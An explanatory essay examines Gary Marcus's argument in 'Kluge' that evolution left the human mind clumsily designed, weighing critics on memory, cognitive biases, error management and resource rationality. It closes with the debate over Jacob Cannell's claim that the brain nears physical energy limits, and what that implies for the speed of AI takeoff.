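# Gary Marcus's view of the mind as a kluge, and whether the brain is a near-optimal design

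## What does Marcus mean by calling the mind a kluge?

In his popular science book *Kluge: The Haphazard Construction of the Human Mind* (Houghton Mifflin, April 2008), the American psychologist Gary Marcus argues that the human mind works, often impressively, but has a clumsy design because evolution built it by altering and adding to the brains of earlier animals. The book is part of an older dispute about how well designed we should expect the products of natural selection to be. Marcus thinks the history of the brain gives little reason to expect people to reason about as well as their information allows, which is how some economists and psychologists model them.

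Marcus earned his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology under the psychologist Steven Pinker and spent most of his academic career at New York University, where he studied how children learn language. He later founded a machine-learning company and became a prominent critic of the AI industry. He told Lehrer, in *Infant language and the imperfect human mind*, that as a schoolboy he had wanted a program to understand language, found that his Commodore 64 could not do it, and grew curious about how people do. In the same interview, he wondered why human memory is so poor compared with a computer's when children learn languages so well.

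The title of Marcus's book, *Kluge*, is an engineer's word, pronounced "klooj" and often spelled "kludge". Wood (2009), in *The human mind as a flawed creation of nature*, quotes the book's definition: a solution that is "clumsy or inelegant yet surprisingly effective". The effectiveness is as much a part of the meaning as the clumsiness. Mirsky (2009), in *The human brain*, a review of the book, gives the classic example of the carbon dioxide filter that kept the Apollo 13 crew alive in 1970, which the astronauts improvised from socks, cardboard and plastic.

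### Why natural selection can stop short

In *Why our brains are so clumsy*, Marcus gives Marchant (2008) two reasons for calling the mind a kluge. The first is that evolution makes a lot of kluges, so a brain probably contains some. The second is that he looked for clumsiness in the human mind and found many cases of it.

The general reason is that selection acts only on variants that already exist. A variant spreads when its bearers leave more offspring than their current rivals do. In a passage of the interview excerpted by The Kurzweil Library (2008), Marcus said that "survival of the fittest" really means the fittest "of the available options".

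In a simple example, five possible designs, A to E, stand in a row with fitness scores of 5, 7, 6, 4 and 9, and a single change can turn a design only into its neighbour. A lineage starts at A. The change to B raises fitness, so B spreads. From B, the lineage can move only to A or C, which both score lower, so selection eliminates those changes and the lineage stays at B. An engineer who could see the whole row would build E, which scores two points higher than B, but the lineage would have to pass through C and D to reach it, losing fitness at both steps. B is a local peak, a design that no small change improves even though a better design exists elsewhere.

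The starting point also matters. If the lineage had begun at D, with a score of 4, both neighbours would have been improvements, and it might have reached E in one step. This is an example of path dependence, in which earlier steps limit which designs a lineage can reach later.

Real evolution is less confined than the row suggests. An organism can vary in thousands of ways, and a lineage that can't improve in one direction may improve in another. Chance can spread a slightly harmful variant through a small population, and a change of climate or diet alters all the scores. So the example proves only that selection can stop short of the best design, and whether it did so in a given organ depends on that organ's history.

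Marcus often returns to the human spine, whose history is fairly clear. He said in a podcast interview, Emerj's *What Our Brains are Good at, and Bad at*, that evolution "makes a local maximum". Another skeleton might have supported an upright body better, but upright walking had to evolve from the spines of four-legged ancestors, which were themselves small variations on those of aquatic animals.

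### New systems over old ones

In *Whats Special About Human Language* (2008), Marcus recalls that as a graduate student he accepted that people learn language with a special module, separate from the rest of the mind. Reading genetics changed his view. Human and chimpanzee genomes overlap by almost 99%, and language appeared within a few hundred thousand years. Marcus thinks this is too little genetic difference and too little time for a new organ to evolve from scratch. He now regards language as a "jury-rigged kluge", made largely of machinery that evolved for other purposes. Brain imaging is consistent with this view, since the classic language regions also take part in music and the control of movement, and other apes have counterparts of them.

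That is good evidence for reuse but weaker evidence for clumsiness. Marcus partly acknowledges this in *Gary Marcus, Kluge*, a discussion that Edelstein, Umbaugh and Marcus (2008) held with readers on an online forum, the WELL. He compares genes there to a programmer's subroutines, pieces of code that many programs can use, and traces both the "power and elegance" of the genome and much of its clumsiness to the same recombination of old parts. Reuse alone is therefore not enough to predict whether a design will be elegant or clumsy.

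In the brain, Marcus finds the clumsiness in the joins between old and new. Mirsky summarises the layering. The hindbrain, which keeps us breathing and balanced, does much what it did in our ancestors half a billion years ago; the midbrain, above it, handles parts of vision and hearing; the forebrain deals with language and decisions, though never without input from the other two. (This is simplified. Fish have forebrains as well, and what is recent in humans is mostly the forebrain's expansion.)

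Marcus maps two ways of thinking onto this anatomy. The older, "reflexive" system is fast and automatic. The "deliberative" system, which is slower and much more recent, weighs reasons and makes long-term plans. Daniel Kahneman later made a similar pair famous as System 1 and System 2. Marcus thinks the problem is that the deliberative system never gained full control. He told Simon, Fletcher and colleagues (2008) later in the forum discussion that the older one, "perhaps simply in virtue of being older, holds the steering wheel". People resolve to lose weight and then drink the milkshake. They can do something stupid while knowing that it is stupid. In a passage that the reviewer Michael Bowen quotes, Marcus takes this as a sign that the brain is "a patchwork of multiple systems working in conflict".

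The "perhaps" matters because age alone does not explain control. A later part can override an earlier one, as a new thermostat overrides an old boiler. Cases like Mirsky's cheesecake also involve two explanations. The reflexive system goes for the 800 calories because, for most of our past, people could not count on finding another 800 soon. This is mismatch, in which a trait that worked well in an ancestral environment works badly in the present one. Only the planner's failure to overrule the craving would be a kluge.

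### Memory, the main case

Marcus gives memory more weight than any other example. In the book, he calls it "the single factor most responsible for human cognitive idiosyncrasy" (quoted in Kirkus Reviews, 2008).

Marcus compares human memory with a computer's. A program stores an item at a numbered location and keeps the number, which it later uses to retrieve the item. Retrieval doesn't depend on what the program was doing a moment earlier or how many similar items are stored elsewhere. Marcus calls this postal-code memory. The comparison came naturally to him, since he says in Nautilus' *Will We Reverse-Engineer the Human Brain Within 50 Years?* that he has always understood the brain to be a computer.

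People have no such numbers, so they recall things by context and cue. To remember someone's name, a person may think of what they were doing when the two of them met, an example that IT World Canada's *Why computer memory can’t fully compete with human brains* takes from a magazine essay by Marcus. Whatever best fits the cues tends to come to mind, even if it is not the item wanted. Marcus told Big Think that the result is "sort of like a shoebox" whose contents are more or less all there but in no order, and we do not quite know how to pull out the right one. Someone looking for their car keys may remember the wrong morning, because "where I put the keys" fits several hundred other mornings as well as this one.

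Marcus argues that this kind of memory evolved because speed mattered more to our ancestors than accuracy about details. Recall driven by cues quickly brings up what the present situation calls for. In Bowen's retelling, an ancestor in the forest who saw claws, heard a growl and ran did better than one who waited to confirm the stripes and whiskers.

It also lets irrelevant things in. Early in the book, Marcus asks readers to memorise a short list of words that includes "adventuresome", then describes a man called Donald who climbs mountains, drives in demolition derbies and wants new thrills. Asked to sum Donald up in a word, readers tend to choose "adventuresome". Mirsky reports that their choice would probably have been harsher if the list had contained "reckless". This example calls for some caution because it is a priming effect, in which an earlier stimulus influences a later judgement.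 Jason Collins, in *Gary Marcus’s Kluge and the benchmark of perfection* (2026), lists several other priming results in the book that failed to replicate, including the claim that people walk more slowly after reading words about old age.

Marcus says a postal-code memory would have been terrifically useful, but that "evolution never discovered the right part of the mountain range". In terms of the worked example, cue-driven recall is the design that scores 7 and postal-code memory is the one that scores 9. The example simply gives those scores, though. Nobody has measured how well a postal-code memory made of neurons would score, or shown that the designs in between would have done worse than what we have. Collins also objects that Marcus leaves out the storage and search such a memory would require.

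### Belief, choice, language and pleasure

Several of the other examples can be traced to memory. Confirmation bias, the habit of noticing evidence that fits one's beliefs, is roughly what a cue-driven memory would produce, since a belief cues memories that support it. Marcus pairs it with motivated reasoning, in which people work harder to find flaws in their opponents' case than in their own. During the 2008 presidential campaign he cited both to explain why, by his estimate, fewer than 5% of American voters would change their minds. This is weak evidence, since voters with settled values can stick with their choice without reasoning badly. He gave Lehrer a stronger example when he asked how people could still believe, 18 months after the invasion, that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

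The book describes well-known ways in which people make inconsistent choices. The central one is framing, where people choose differently between the same options depending on how they are described. People favour a medical programme when its results are given as lives saved, but turn against it when the same numbers are given as deaths. Marcus also discusses Christmas clubs, savings schemes that lock money away until December. He sees them as a kluge too, a clumsy but workable way for people to counter their own lack of self-control.

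Language interests Marcus mainly because it is ambiguous. He told Lehrer that programming languages and mathematical notation have no ambiguity, while essentially all human languages are full of it, much of it unintended. He disagrees here with the linguist Noam Chomsky, who has argued that language comes close to an ideal system. In a public lecture, *Language as Kluge*, Marcus (2010) contrasted his view with what he saw as a revival of the idea that people are rational and optimal.

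Marcus's examples about pleasure include cheesecake, smoking, drinking and an experiment on happiness. Researchers asked students how happy they were with life in general and how many dates they had had in the past month. The answers were unrelated when the happiness question came first, but when the dating question came first, as Mirsky describes it, students judged their whole lives by their dating. Marcus applies the same idea to mental illness, though he warns that he has no clinical training. A bad mood brings back bad memories, which worsen the mood, and he suspects that this loop predisposes people to depression but doesn't fully explain it.

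### A weak claim and a strong one

All these examples involve two claims, and the argument is easier to judge if we separate them. The weak claim is that the mind is imperfect and shows traces of its evolutionary history. The strong claim is that path dependence caused particular errors and that a better design was possible.

Few biologists would dispute the weak claim. *Neuroscience needs evolution* (2022) makes the same point against colleagues who treat natural selection as a procedure for finding optimal solutions. Evolution varies an ancestral system and keeps what happens to be useful, and it is "not directed toward any goal". To support the strong claim, someone would have to describe, for each error, a design that works better under the same limits of energy, skull size and development, and give reasons to think our ancestors could not have reached it by useful steps. The spine example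 nearly meets this standard, but most of the mental examples do not. According to Collins, most chapters end with the remark that a deliberative system sits on top of a reflexive one, and say little about how that arrangement evolved. An error might equally be an adaptation, a tradeoff for some other benefit, or a mismatch with the modern environment.

Marcus's conclusions depend on these claims to different degrees. His case against creationism requires only the weak one. A "half-baked spine", in the phrase Wood quotes, fits only selection, whereas a perfect eye would fit an all-knowing designer equally well. Marcus places himself in a tradition that includes Darwin, who opened *The Descent of Man* with a list of useless features such as wisdom teeth and the tailbone, and the later biologist Stephen Jay Gould.

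Marcus also challenges the assumption that evolution normally produces an optimum. He told the forum that three sorts of people find it attractive: the religious, the mathematically inclined who like to capture humans in elegant equations, and admirers of biology who forget that evolution "has downs along with its ups". He also thinks that evolutionary psychology, which explains the mind by the problems our stone-age ancestors faced, overstates how well the mind fitted even that world. The weak claim is enough reason not to assume optimality by default, but it cannot show that any given faculty falls far short of the best achievable.

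The book closes with 13 pieces of practical advice, such as considering alternative hypotheses and putting off important decisions when tired. Marcus's favourite, from the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer, is to replace a vague goal with a plan of the form "if I am in situation X, I do Y". "When I see a chocolate cake, I will sit on my hands" gives the reflexive system a cue to react to, which "I need to eat better" does not. If such plans work, they work whatever the origin of the weakness, so their success would not be evidence for the strong claim.

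### The 2009 Singularity Summit

The book soon found readers among people interested in advanced AI. Wood bought his copy because it was on the recommended reading list for the 2009 Singularity Summit, a New York conference on the prospect of machines more intelligent than people. Marcus gave a talk there called "The Fallibility and Improvability of the Human Mind". According to a live report by The New Atlantis (2009), he discussed the spine, lost keys, the fixed locations of computer memory, and then framing, which he attributed to our remembering best what we heard last. He ended by saying that the present state of human biology is an accident and could be improved "if we dare".

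The reporter found the claim "short on evidence and long on opinion" and complained that Marcus had not asked whether an apparent bug might be a feature. An audience member brought up the rare people who seem to remember everything. Marcus replied that they obsessively record their own lives, which strengthens their memory. He added that the best-known of them, Jill Price, suffers from being unable to forget, but that he knew of another who seemed quite happy.

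Marcus had in mind improvements to human beings. He has suggested a search-engine-like brain chip that would provide something closer to postal-code memory, though he told Emerj that nobody yet knows where in the brain a thought such as a person's name is located. His views on how to build artificial minds are a separate matter, but interviewers soon discussed the two together. In *Gary Marcus on AI*, Danaylov (2012) covered the mind as a kluge, brain simulation, the singularity and the ethics of "friendly AI" with him in one conversation.

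## Do human errors show that the mind is badly designed?

An error does not by itself show how it arose. In *Gary Marcus's Kluge and the benchmark of perfection*, Jason Collins gives four possible explanations for an apparent flaw in the mind. It could be a kluge left behind by path dependence, an adaptation that looks wrong but solves a recurring problem, a trade-off in which fixing the fault would make something else worse, or a mismatch between an old habit and a new environment. Collins complains that Marcus usually stops at the first explanation.

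These explanations make different predictions, so evidence can in principle distinguish them. An adaptive error should shrink in situations where it brings no benefit. If a flaw is one side of a trade-off, people or machines without it should do worse at something else. A mismatched habit should still work well in conditions like those in which it evolved. A kluge is the hardest to establish, because that requires evidence about a better design that we don't have. The retina is the usual example of a case where such evidence exists. In human eyes the nerve fibres run in front of the light receptors and leave a blind spot where they exit. Octopus eyes, which evolved separately, have the fibres behind the receptors and no blind spot, so living tissue can form the better layout. Marcus compares human memory with a computer's, which is much weaker evidence of what an animal could have grown.

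### Errors that may not be there

All four explanations assume that the error is real, but Collins lists three experiments in Marcus's book that did not replicate. In one, words about old age supposedly slowed people's walking, but in later tests people slowed down only when the person timing them knew what was being tested. Contrary to the other two, holding a pen between the teeth, which forces a smile, does not make cartoons funnier, and thinking about professors rather than football hooligans does not improve trivia scores. Collins advises disbelieving similar studies from that period by default, including those that nobody has rerun.

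Losing the priming evidence mainly weakens Marcus's claim that irrelevant cues affect people's judgements. He can still cite ordinary forgetting, confusion between similar memories and eyewitness mistakes, which rest on separate research. Collins, who does not admire the book, thinks Marcus could find enough sound experiments today to make the same point, though with less novelty.

Other errors are real but may come more from the way experiments pose problems than from the design of the mind. Haselton, Bryant and colleagues (2009), in *Adaptive rationality*, include some cases of base-rate neglect among these. People neglect base rates when they ignore how common something is, for instance when they conclude from a positive test alone that a patient has a rare disease. Psychologists often pose such problems as abstract probabilities, a format our ancestors never met. Haselton and colleagues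 accept that kluges exist, and cite Marcus on the retina, but contend that they are rare, or minor parts of systems that otherwise work well, though it is hard to see how anyone would count them.

### What the reviewers objected to

The most detailed criticism of the book came from two evolutionary psychologists, Liddle and Shackelford (2009), in *The Human Mind Isn't Perfect*. They object first to the standard by which Marcus judges the mind. He writes that evolution can get stuck short of the "highest conceivable summit", and they ask what that summit would be. Turning the retina round would remove the blind spot, but X-ray vision and eyes in the back of the head would also be useful, and there is no obvious point at which to stop adding improvements. An adaptation solves a problem in a particular environment, so in their view it makes no sense to call one optimal or perfect in general.

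This objection is weaker than it looks, because Marcus only has to show that a better design is possible under the same constraints, not a perfect one. The objection does count against his comparison of human memory with computer memory.

Liddle and Shackelford's second complaint is that Marcus attacks a position no evolutionary psychologist holds. He quotes John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of the field, as writing that selection accumulates "superlatively well engineered" designs, and he takes this as a claim of optimality. Liddle and Shackelford reply that a hard disk is also superlatively well engineered, but has a nominal life of five years. The same sentence, they add, describes selection as choosing the best of the variants "that actually appear", which is nearly Marcus's own view.

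Annie Murphy Paul made a similar charge in the *New York Times*, writing that Marcus had set up a straw man, the infallible mind. The anthropologist Greg Downey quotes her in Neuroanthropology's *Review of Marcus' 'Kluge'*. He had not yet read the book but defended its central idea. He thinks people who constantly speak of selection "designing" organs for their present use need to be reminded that nobody designed those organs.

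The third complaint is the most damaging, because it concerns Marcus's own explanations. Liddle and Shackelford point out that he gives adaptive explanations of the sort he criticises and offers no evidence to test them. He explains cue-driven memory by our ancestors' need for speed. He suggests that people prefer the familiar because creatures that did so may have left more offspring, and that people favour the present over the future because our ancestors could not count on surviving.

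Marcus can answer that a trait can have an adaptive explanation and still be a kluge. In the earlier row of five designs, B spread because it beat A, though E was better still. We can learn from the reason a trait spread which rivals it beat, but nothing about designs it never competed with. The reviewers concede much of this. They quote a 1998 paper, co-written by Shackelford, that describes adaptations as "jerry-rigged" solutions, and conclude that every adaptation is a kluge to some degree. The two sides still disagree about how far particular faculties fall short, which neither side measures.

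The psychology blog Mind Hacks, whose author respects Marcus's research, called the book "glib and unconvincing". Siegal (2008), in *Swirling synapses*, liked it better but pointed out that we would lose much of our humour without ambiguity in language, a benefit Marcus had missed. This is a reason to value ambiguity, but it isn't evidence that selection preserved ambiguity for the sake of humour. Siegal also complained that Marcus says almost nothing about culture. If societies differ in how well their members reason about mathematics or science, then evolved design can't fully explain why people reason badly.

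### When it pays to be wrong

*Error Management Theory* (Haselton and Buss, 2000), one of the studies Marcus criticises, is an example of a testable adaptive explanation. It starts from two mistakes people can make when judging under uncertainty. A false alarm is acting on something that isn't so, and a miss is failing to act on something that is. Guarding against one produces more of the other. If misses harmed our ancestors more than false alarms did over many generations, selection should have favoured people who leaned towards false alarms, even if they made more mistakes in total.

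Suppose a miss means a loss of 10 units and a false alarm means a loss of 1. If the probability that the danger or opportunity is real is p, the average loss is 10p from holding back and 1 − p from acting. Acting is better when 10p is greater than 1 − p, which happens when p is above 1/11, or about 9%. In 100 cases where the probability is 10%, someone who always acts is wrong 90 times and loses 90 units, while someone who never acts is wrong only 10 times but loses 100.

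Haselton and Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, apply the same reasoning to an animal that sees something long and thin in the grass. Suppose sticks are nine times as common as snakes, and a needless retreat does 1 unit of harm. If overlooking a snake does 50 units, the animal should retreat even when what it sees fits a stick five times better than it fits a snake. But if the snakes are nearly harmless, and overlooking one also does only 1 unit of harm, the bias should reverse and the animal should ignore many real snakes. The theory therefore predicts the direction of a bias from the harm each error does, rather than justifying bias in general.

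Marcus objected to Haselton and Buss's claims about sex. Men tend to see more sexual interest in women's behaviour than women do. Haselton and Buss explain this by the consequences of each mistake for ancestral men. A failed approach wasted some time, while a missed opportunity could mean one fewer child. In their first study, 217 students rated how much sexual interest acts such as smiling at a party indicate. On a seven-point scale, men's ratings averaged 3.70 and women's 3.39. The difference was small, and men gave higher ratings whether a woman or a man performed the acts. That pattern would fit equally well with a general tendency among men to see sexual interest in anyone's behaviour.

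Haselton and Buss's better evidence comes from a prediction. If the bias exists because of missed chances to mate, it should disappear when a man judges his sister's intentions. In a second study, with 289 participants, they found that it did. Nobody would have expected this from the kluge view alone. Still, men know their sisters much better than they know other women, and familiarity might remove the error without any special adaptation.

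People can also behave in a biased way without believing anything false. McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, imagine a man for whom approaching a woman is worthwhile if his chance of success is above 1%. He knows that 2% of women would welcome him, so he approaches them all. Although 98% turn him down, he has no false beliefs. Error management explains false beliefs only if we also assume that something prevents people from forming accurate ones.

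Marcus can use that assumption to argue his case. An engineer would design the mind to estimate the odds accurately and then weigh the costs. If men really do overestimate women's interest, the bias would be both an adaptation and a kluge, because it would produce the useful behaviour but mislead them whenever they needed the estimate for another purpose.

### Is forgetting a fault?

Marcus's main example of bad design is memory, where the adaptive side has unusually good data. Anderson and Schooler (1991), in *Reflections of the Environment in Memory*, reject the common view that forgetting shows memory is badly designed. A system that manages a vast store can't keep every item within easy reach. It does best to put first whatever its owner is most likely to need, and to stop searching when the next item is too unlikely to be useful to justify the effort of considering it.

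They studied three records of daily life to find out what people need to remember: two years of *New York Times* headlines, the words that adults spoke to young children, and the senders of nearly five years of Anderson's e-mail. Readers of a headline that mentions Gaddafi, for example, need to remember who he is. For each record, they took stretches of 100 days or 100 utterances and examined how the odds of an item appearing next depended on the time since it last appeared. In the headlines, each doubling of the gap cut the odds by about 40%, whether the gap went from two days to four or from 20 to 40. This pattern is called a power law, and it differs from radioactive decay, in which the same fraction disappears every day.

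Forgetting also follows a power law. In the 1880s Hermann Ebbinghaus learned lists of nonsense syllables and relearned them after delays of between 20 minutes and 31 days. Each doubling of the delay reduced the effort he saved in relearning by about 8%. When people study something twice, a long interval between the two sessions helps them if the test comes much later, but hurts them if the test comes soon. Anderson and Schooler found the same pattern in words that had appeared twice in the headlines.

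The rates differ, 8% in one case and 40% in the other, and the two psychologists claim only that the curves have the same form. They think the environment caused memory to work this way, but grant that someone could call the match a coincidence. If they are right, much forgetting is a sensible response to the effort of searching memory. But they take that effort as given. Marcus complains that evolution gave us a memory in which search takes so much effort and is so unreliable, and coping well with that problem doesn't show that it was unavoidable.

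Perfect retention might cause problems. *How Smart Forgetting Helps Heuristic Inference* describes a professional mnemonist who had memorised thousands of words and found it slow and difficult to erase the ones he no longer needed. One unusual man is weak evidence for a trade-off, though, and the more systematic evidence comes from artificial networks.

In *Learning and development in neural networks*, Elman (1993) trained a small network to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial language. The sentences had clauses inside clauses, as in "the boys who the girl chases see the dog", where "see" has to agree with "boys" and "chases" with "girl". A network with full memory from the start failed to learn the grammar. Elman then erased the network's record of earlier words after every three or four words, and lengthened this span in stages until no limit remained. The network then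 learned the language well. The early limit had confined it to short stretches of text, which contain the simplest patterns. Elman suggested that children's limited memory might help them in the same way.

Collins cites this experiment against Marcus and regrets that the book leaves it out, but he does not mention later work that challenged it. Rohde and Plaut (1999), in *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence*, trained similar networks and found that they needed no such limits. When the researchers made the artificial languages more like English, by restricting which words made sense together, starting with a limited memory hindered learning. In a reply with the same main title, Marcus (1999) asked whether such networks could remove the need for learning devices specific to language. He therefore knew the dispute first-hand and could have discussed Elman's result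 in *Kluge*, but by 2008 it was no longer much of an objection to him.

More recent work has partly revived the idea. In *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, Thamma and Heilbron (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on about as many words as a child hears in the first two to five years. Models whose memory began to fade immediately did worse than models with perfect memory. Models that kept the latest three to seven words intact while earlier ones faded did better than those with perfect memory, both at predicting words and on a test of grammar. But they were worse at predicting how long people take to read each word, so human-like memory did not make them resemble people in every way.

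So forgetting can help a learner under some conditions, and Marcus was wrong to consider only its drawbacks. But these experiments concern the loss of exact words within seconds, so they don't explain why someone can't remember where the car keys are.

### Rational use of a limited mind

Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths drew many such ideas together in 2020 under the name "resource rationality", which means making the best use of limited time, memory and computation, even if errors result. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes the formal step, which is to weigh the resources used in thinking against the quality of the decision when calculating what is best for the thinker.

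Suppose a right answer is worth 10 points and each second spent on it subtracts 0.3 points. A quick guess takes one second and is right 80% of the time, while careful thought takes ten seconds and is right 95% of the time. Guessing then averages 7.7 points (8 − 0.3) and careful thought averages 6.5 (9.5 − 3), so a rational person guesses and gets one answer in five wrong. If each second subtracts only 0.1 points, careful thought scores higher, averaging 8.5 points to 7.9.

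*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) gives examples of apparent flaws that may be good uses of limited time. Habits can spare people effortful planning when time is short. People may overweight extreme events because they sample possibilities in a sensible way. Someone with time to imagine only a few outcomes should include the ones that matter most.

Marcus could accept all of this, because resource rationality concerns how well people use the mind they have, while his claim is about why they have that mind. People could make the best possible use of a badly designed mind. Even if their choices were near-optimal for earning points under a given limit on memory, that would not show whether evolution could have supplied a better memory.

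A more serious worry is that researchers can choose the limits after they have seen the errors, and so make almost any behaviour look rational. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) argues that unless theories of reading specify the limits, researchers can attribute any departure from optimal prediction to some limit after the fact. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026) calls Lieder and Griffiths's presentation largely informal, and notes that it does not explicitly cover how to fit and compare models using human data. The remedy is to measure the limits independently. In the guessing example, someone who knew beforehand how much people lose with each second could make a testable prediction about when they will switch from guessing to thinking.

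Marcus had already made a similar criticism with the computer scientist Ernest Davis in *How Robust Are Probabilistic Models of Higher-Level Cognition?* (2013). They examined Bayesian models, which treat thinking as updating beliefs by the rules of probability. Several prominent researchers had used such models to argue that people are near-optimal at drawing conclusions from the evidence and prior knowledge they have.

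Marcus and Davis argued, first, that these researchers tended to report the tasks at which people do well. In one study, people judged whether a tower of blocks would fall, and a model that combined Newton's physics with slightly blurred vision predicted their answers closely. Marcus and Davis applied the same model to a balance beam, which involves the same physics. The model predicted that people would always be right, but children and many adults get such problems wrong, often because they count the weights and ignore their distance from the pivot. Marcus and Davis also made a table pairing apparent successes with failures in the same field. They paired Anderson and Schooler's work on memory with mistaken eyewitnesses and interference between memories.

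Marcus and Davis also argued that a model's success can depend on assumptions that nobody has checked. Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum had asked people to guess the length of a poem from the line number of a friend's favourite line, and reported that the guesses were indistinguishable from optimal predictions. Their model assumed that a favourite line is equally likely to come from anywhere in a poem. Marcus and Davis looked at a collection of favourite passages and found that most were first or last lines, with last lines about twice as common as first. With that correction, the model makes very different predictions.

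Noah Goodman and colleagues replied in the same journal in 2015. They found the criticisms useful but denied that the criticisms revealed a systematic problem with probabilistic models. The poem example partly supports both sides. The original assumption was wrong and had made the model look better than it was, but Marcus and Davis could show this only because the model was precise enough for them to replace the assumption and see what changed.

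Marcus's own theory is harder to test in that way. Jones and Love (2011) compared purely rational models to evolutionary psychology because both tend to set aside the mechanisms that produce behaviour. Marcus does propose mechanisms, a reflexive system and a deliberative one, but he doesn't say how often the reflexive system should override the deliberative one, or in which tasks. Anyone can attribute an error to a kluge after the fact, as easily as to a memory limit. Haselton and Buss's claim about sisters may have another explanation, but the students' answers could have disproved it.

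## Is the brain close to a limit that AI will also meet?

Marcus and his critics disagree about how good the human mind could have been, but have no agreed way to measure this. In *Brain Efficiency*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, Jacob Cannell (2022) used a measure from physics, comparing the energy the brain uses with the least a conventional computer would need for the same work. He concluded that the brain is near that minimum.

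The brain's distance from the physical limit matters to forecasters because it affects how quickly AI could go from human level to far beyond it, a transition called takeoff. If the brain falls short of the limit by a factor of a million, engineers who had just matched it could still improve their chips a millionfold. Cannell equates that improvement, about 20 doublings, to perhaps two decades of progress at the pace of the time, and he allows that machines designing their own hardware could achieve it much faster. The result would be a fast takeoff. But if the brain is already near the limit, engineers will have used up most of the available gains by the time they match it, and takeoff should be slower.

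### The energy estimate

A computer must release at least kT ln 2 of heat for each bit of information it erases, where T is the temperature in kelvin, k is Boltzmann's constant and ln 2 is about 0.69. This minimum is called the Landauer limit, after the physicist Rolf Landauer. At body temperature it is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, or just under 0.02 electronvolts.

Cannell argues that no useful machine can work at that minimum, because random thermal motion would flip a bit about half the time if it were held with so little energy. He estimates that noisy work needs at least 0.1 electronvolts and reliable work needs about 1 electronvolt.

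He then asks what a synapse does. Synapses are the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another, and Cannell treats each signal as a multiplication, of the incoming signal by the strength of the connection. The brain performs it with a crowd of charged particles, and the size of the crowd limits the precision. Random variation averages out only with the square root of the number of particles, so each extra bit of precision takes four times as many. Eight bits, enough to distinguish 256 levels, would need 4⁸ or about 65,000, which is close to Cannell's round figure of 100,000. The rest is arithmetic:

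- 100,000 carriers × 0.1 electronvolts = 10,000 electronvolts, or about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules per operation
- 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations per second × 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules = 0.16 to 1.6 watts

Cannell adds between 0.1 and 1 watt for sending signals along the brain's wiring, which brings the minimum to between 0.26 and 2.6 watts. He estimates that the brain uses roughly 10 watts, or about 4 to 40 times the minimum.

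By the same figures, though, one synaptic operation uses more than 500,000 times the Landauer limit for a single bit. If a synaptic operation does only about one bit's worth of useful work, the brain uses nearly six orders of magnitude more energy than it needs to. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects a fast takeoff, claimed roughly this gap in 2021, and Cannell has attacked him for it. They disagree more about how much computation the brain does than about how much heat it produces.

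Physicists had discussed the question before Cannell did. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), the physicist Jess Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near Landauer's limit, and mentioned cells that use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020), David Wolpert said that the brain's enormous energy use is a reason to presume that evolution has made it very economical. Both could be right, since a brain could be about as economical as cells allow and still be far from Landauer's limit.

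### The prize contest

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel was impressed by Cannell's analysis but could not judge it himself, so in April 2023 he announced a *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*. The announcement drew more than 100 technical comments, many about wires.

Cannell pictures a wire, or a nerve fibre, as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long. Each tile copies the bit from the one before and gives off at least 0.1 electronvolts. The total is 10 to 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), which is about what real chips lose. DaemonicSigil (2023), in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, objected that moving a bit doesn't erase it. For example, a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

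Steven Byrnes (2023), in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, explained why ordinary wires don't fit the tile picture either. When the voltage at one end of a short wire rises, it rises along the whole wire at practically the same time, so the signal isn't copied from one tile to the next. Energy is lost in charging the wire, and the loss grows with the square of the voltage. Normal transistors need about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a signal could travel down the wire at less than one millivolt. Chips use the higher voltage for both switching and signaling because that is far easier to build, and by Byrnes's rough estimate their wires lose about a million times more energy than the physical minimum. He doesn't expect anyone to achieve that saving soon. He considers the match between Cannell's figure and real chips a coincidence.

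Another contestant, spxtr, found a counterexample in a commercially available coaxial cable. A hundred metres of the cable loses about nine tenths of the power put into it, but in theory it can carry 160 billion bits a second. At that rate, the loss is about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, less than a hundredth of Cannell's supposed minimum.

Cannell had exempted optical and superconducting links from the start. In reply to Byrnes, he regretted using the word "fundamental" and said he meant a trade-off in which wires can save energy by being larger or slower. This is a reasonable defence of the brain, since a coaxial cable is too large to fit between two neurons. But it is a weaker claim about machines, because an engineer with more room can use larger wires to save energy.

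Cannell gave a similar answer when DaemonicSigil pointed out that a computer could recover much of the energy it uses to hold a bit, and lose only the Landauer minimum. He said his limit applied only to conventional machines. Recovering that energy would take a reversible computer, which avoids erasing its intermediate results, and hardly anyone is trying to build one. Wolpert had said that physicists in his field regard reversible computing as a non-starter.

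The precision of synapses affects the minimum power at least as much as the wires do. Cannell chose eight bits partly because artificial networks seem to need between five and eight bits per connection to learn. But the measurements he cites, from synapses in the hippocampus, were about five bits. At that precision a synapse needs only 4⁵, or about 1,000, carriers, and the minimum power for all the brain's synapses drops about a hundredfold, to between 0.0016 and 0.016 watts. Cannell grants that most synapses are less precise than eight bits, but expects the few precise ones to account for most of the energy.

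Some commenters on the prize announcement doubted that precision was the right thing to count. One compared the brain to a gas. Simulating the particles in a container might take 10¹⁵ operations a second, but that doesn't mean the gas is performing them. Imitating a synapse may likewise take much more computation than the synapse contributes to thought. Cannell answered that a synapse also has to store the connection's strength, adjust it during learning and amplify the signal, and that a digital circuit doing all this would need at least 10,000 transistors. He considered how well the brain uses its synapses to be a question about software.

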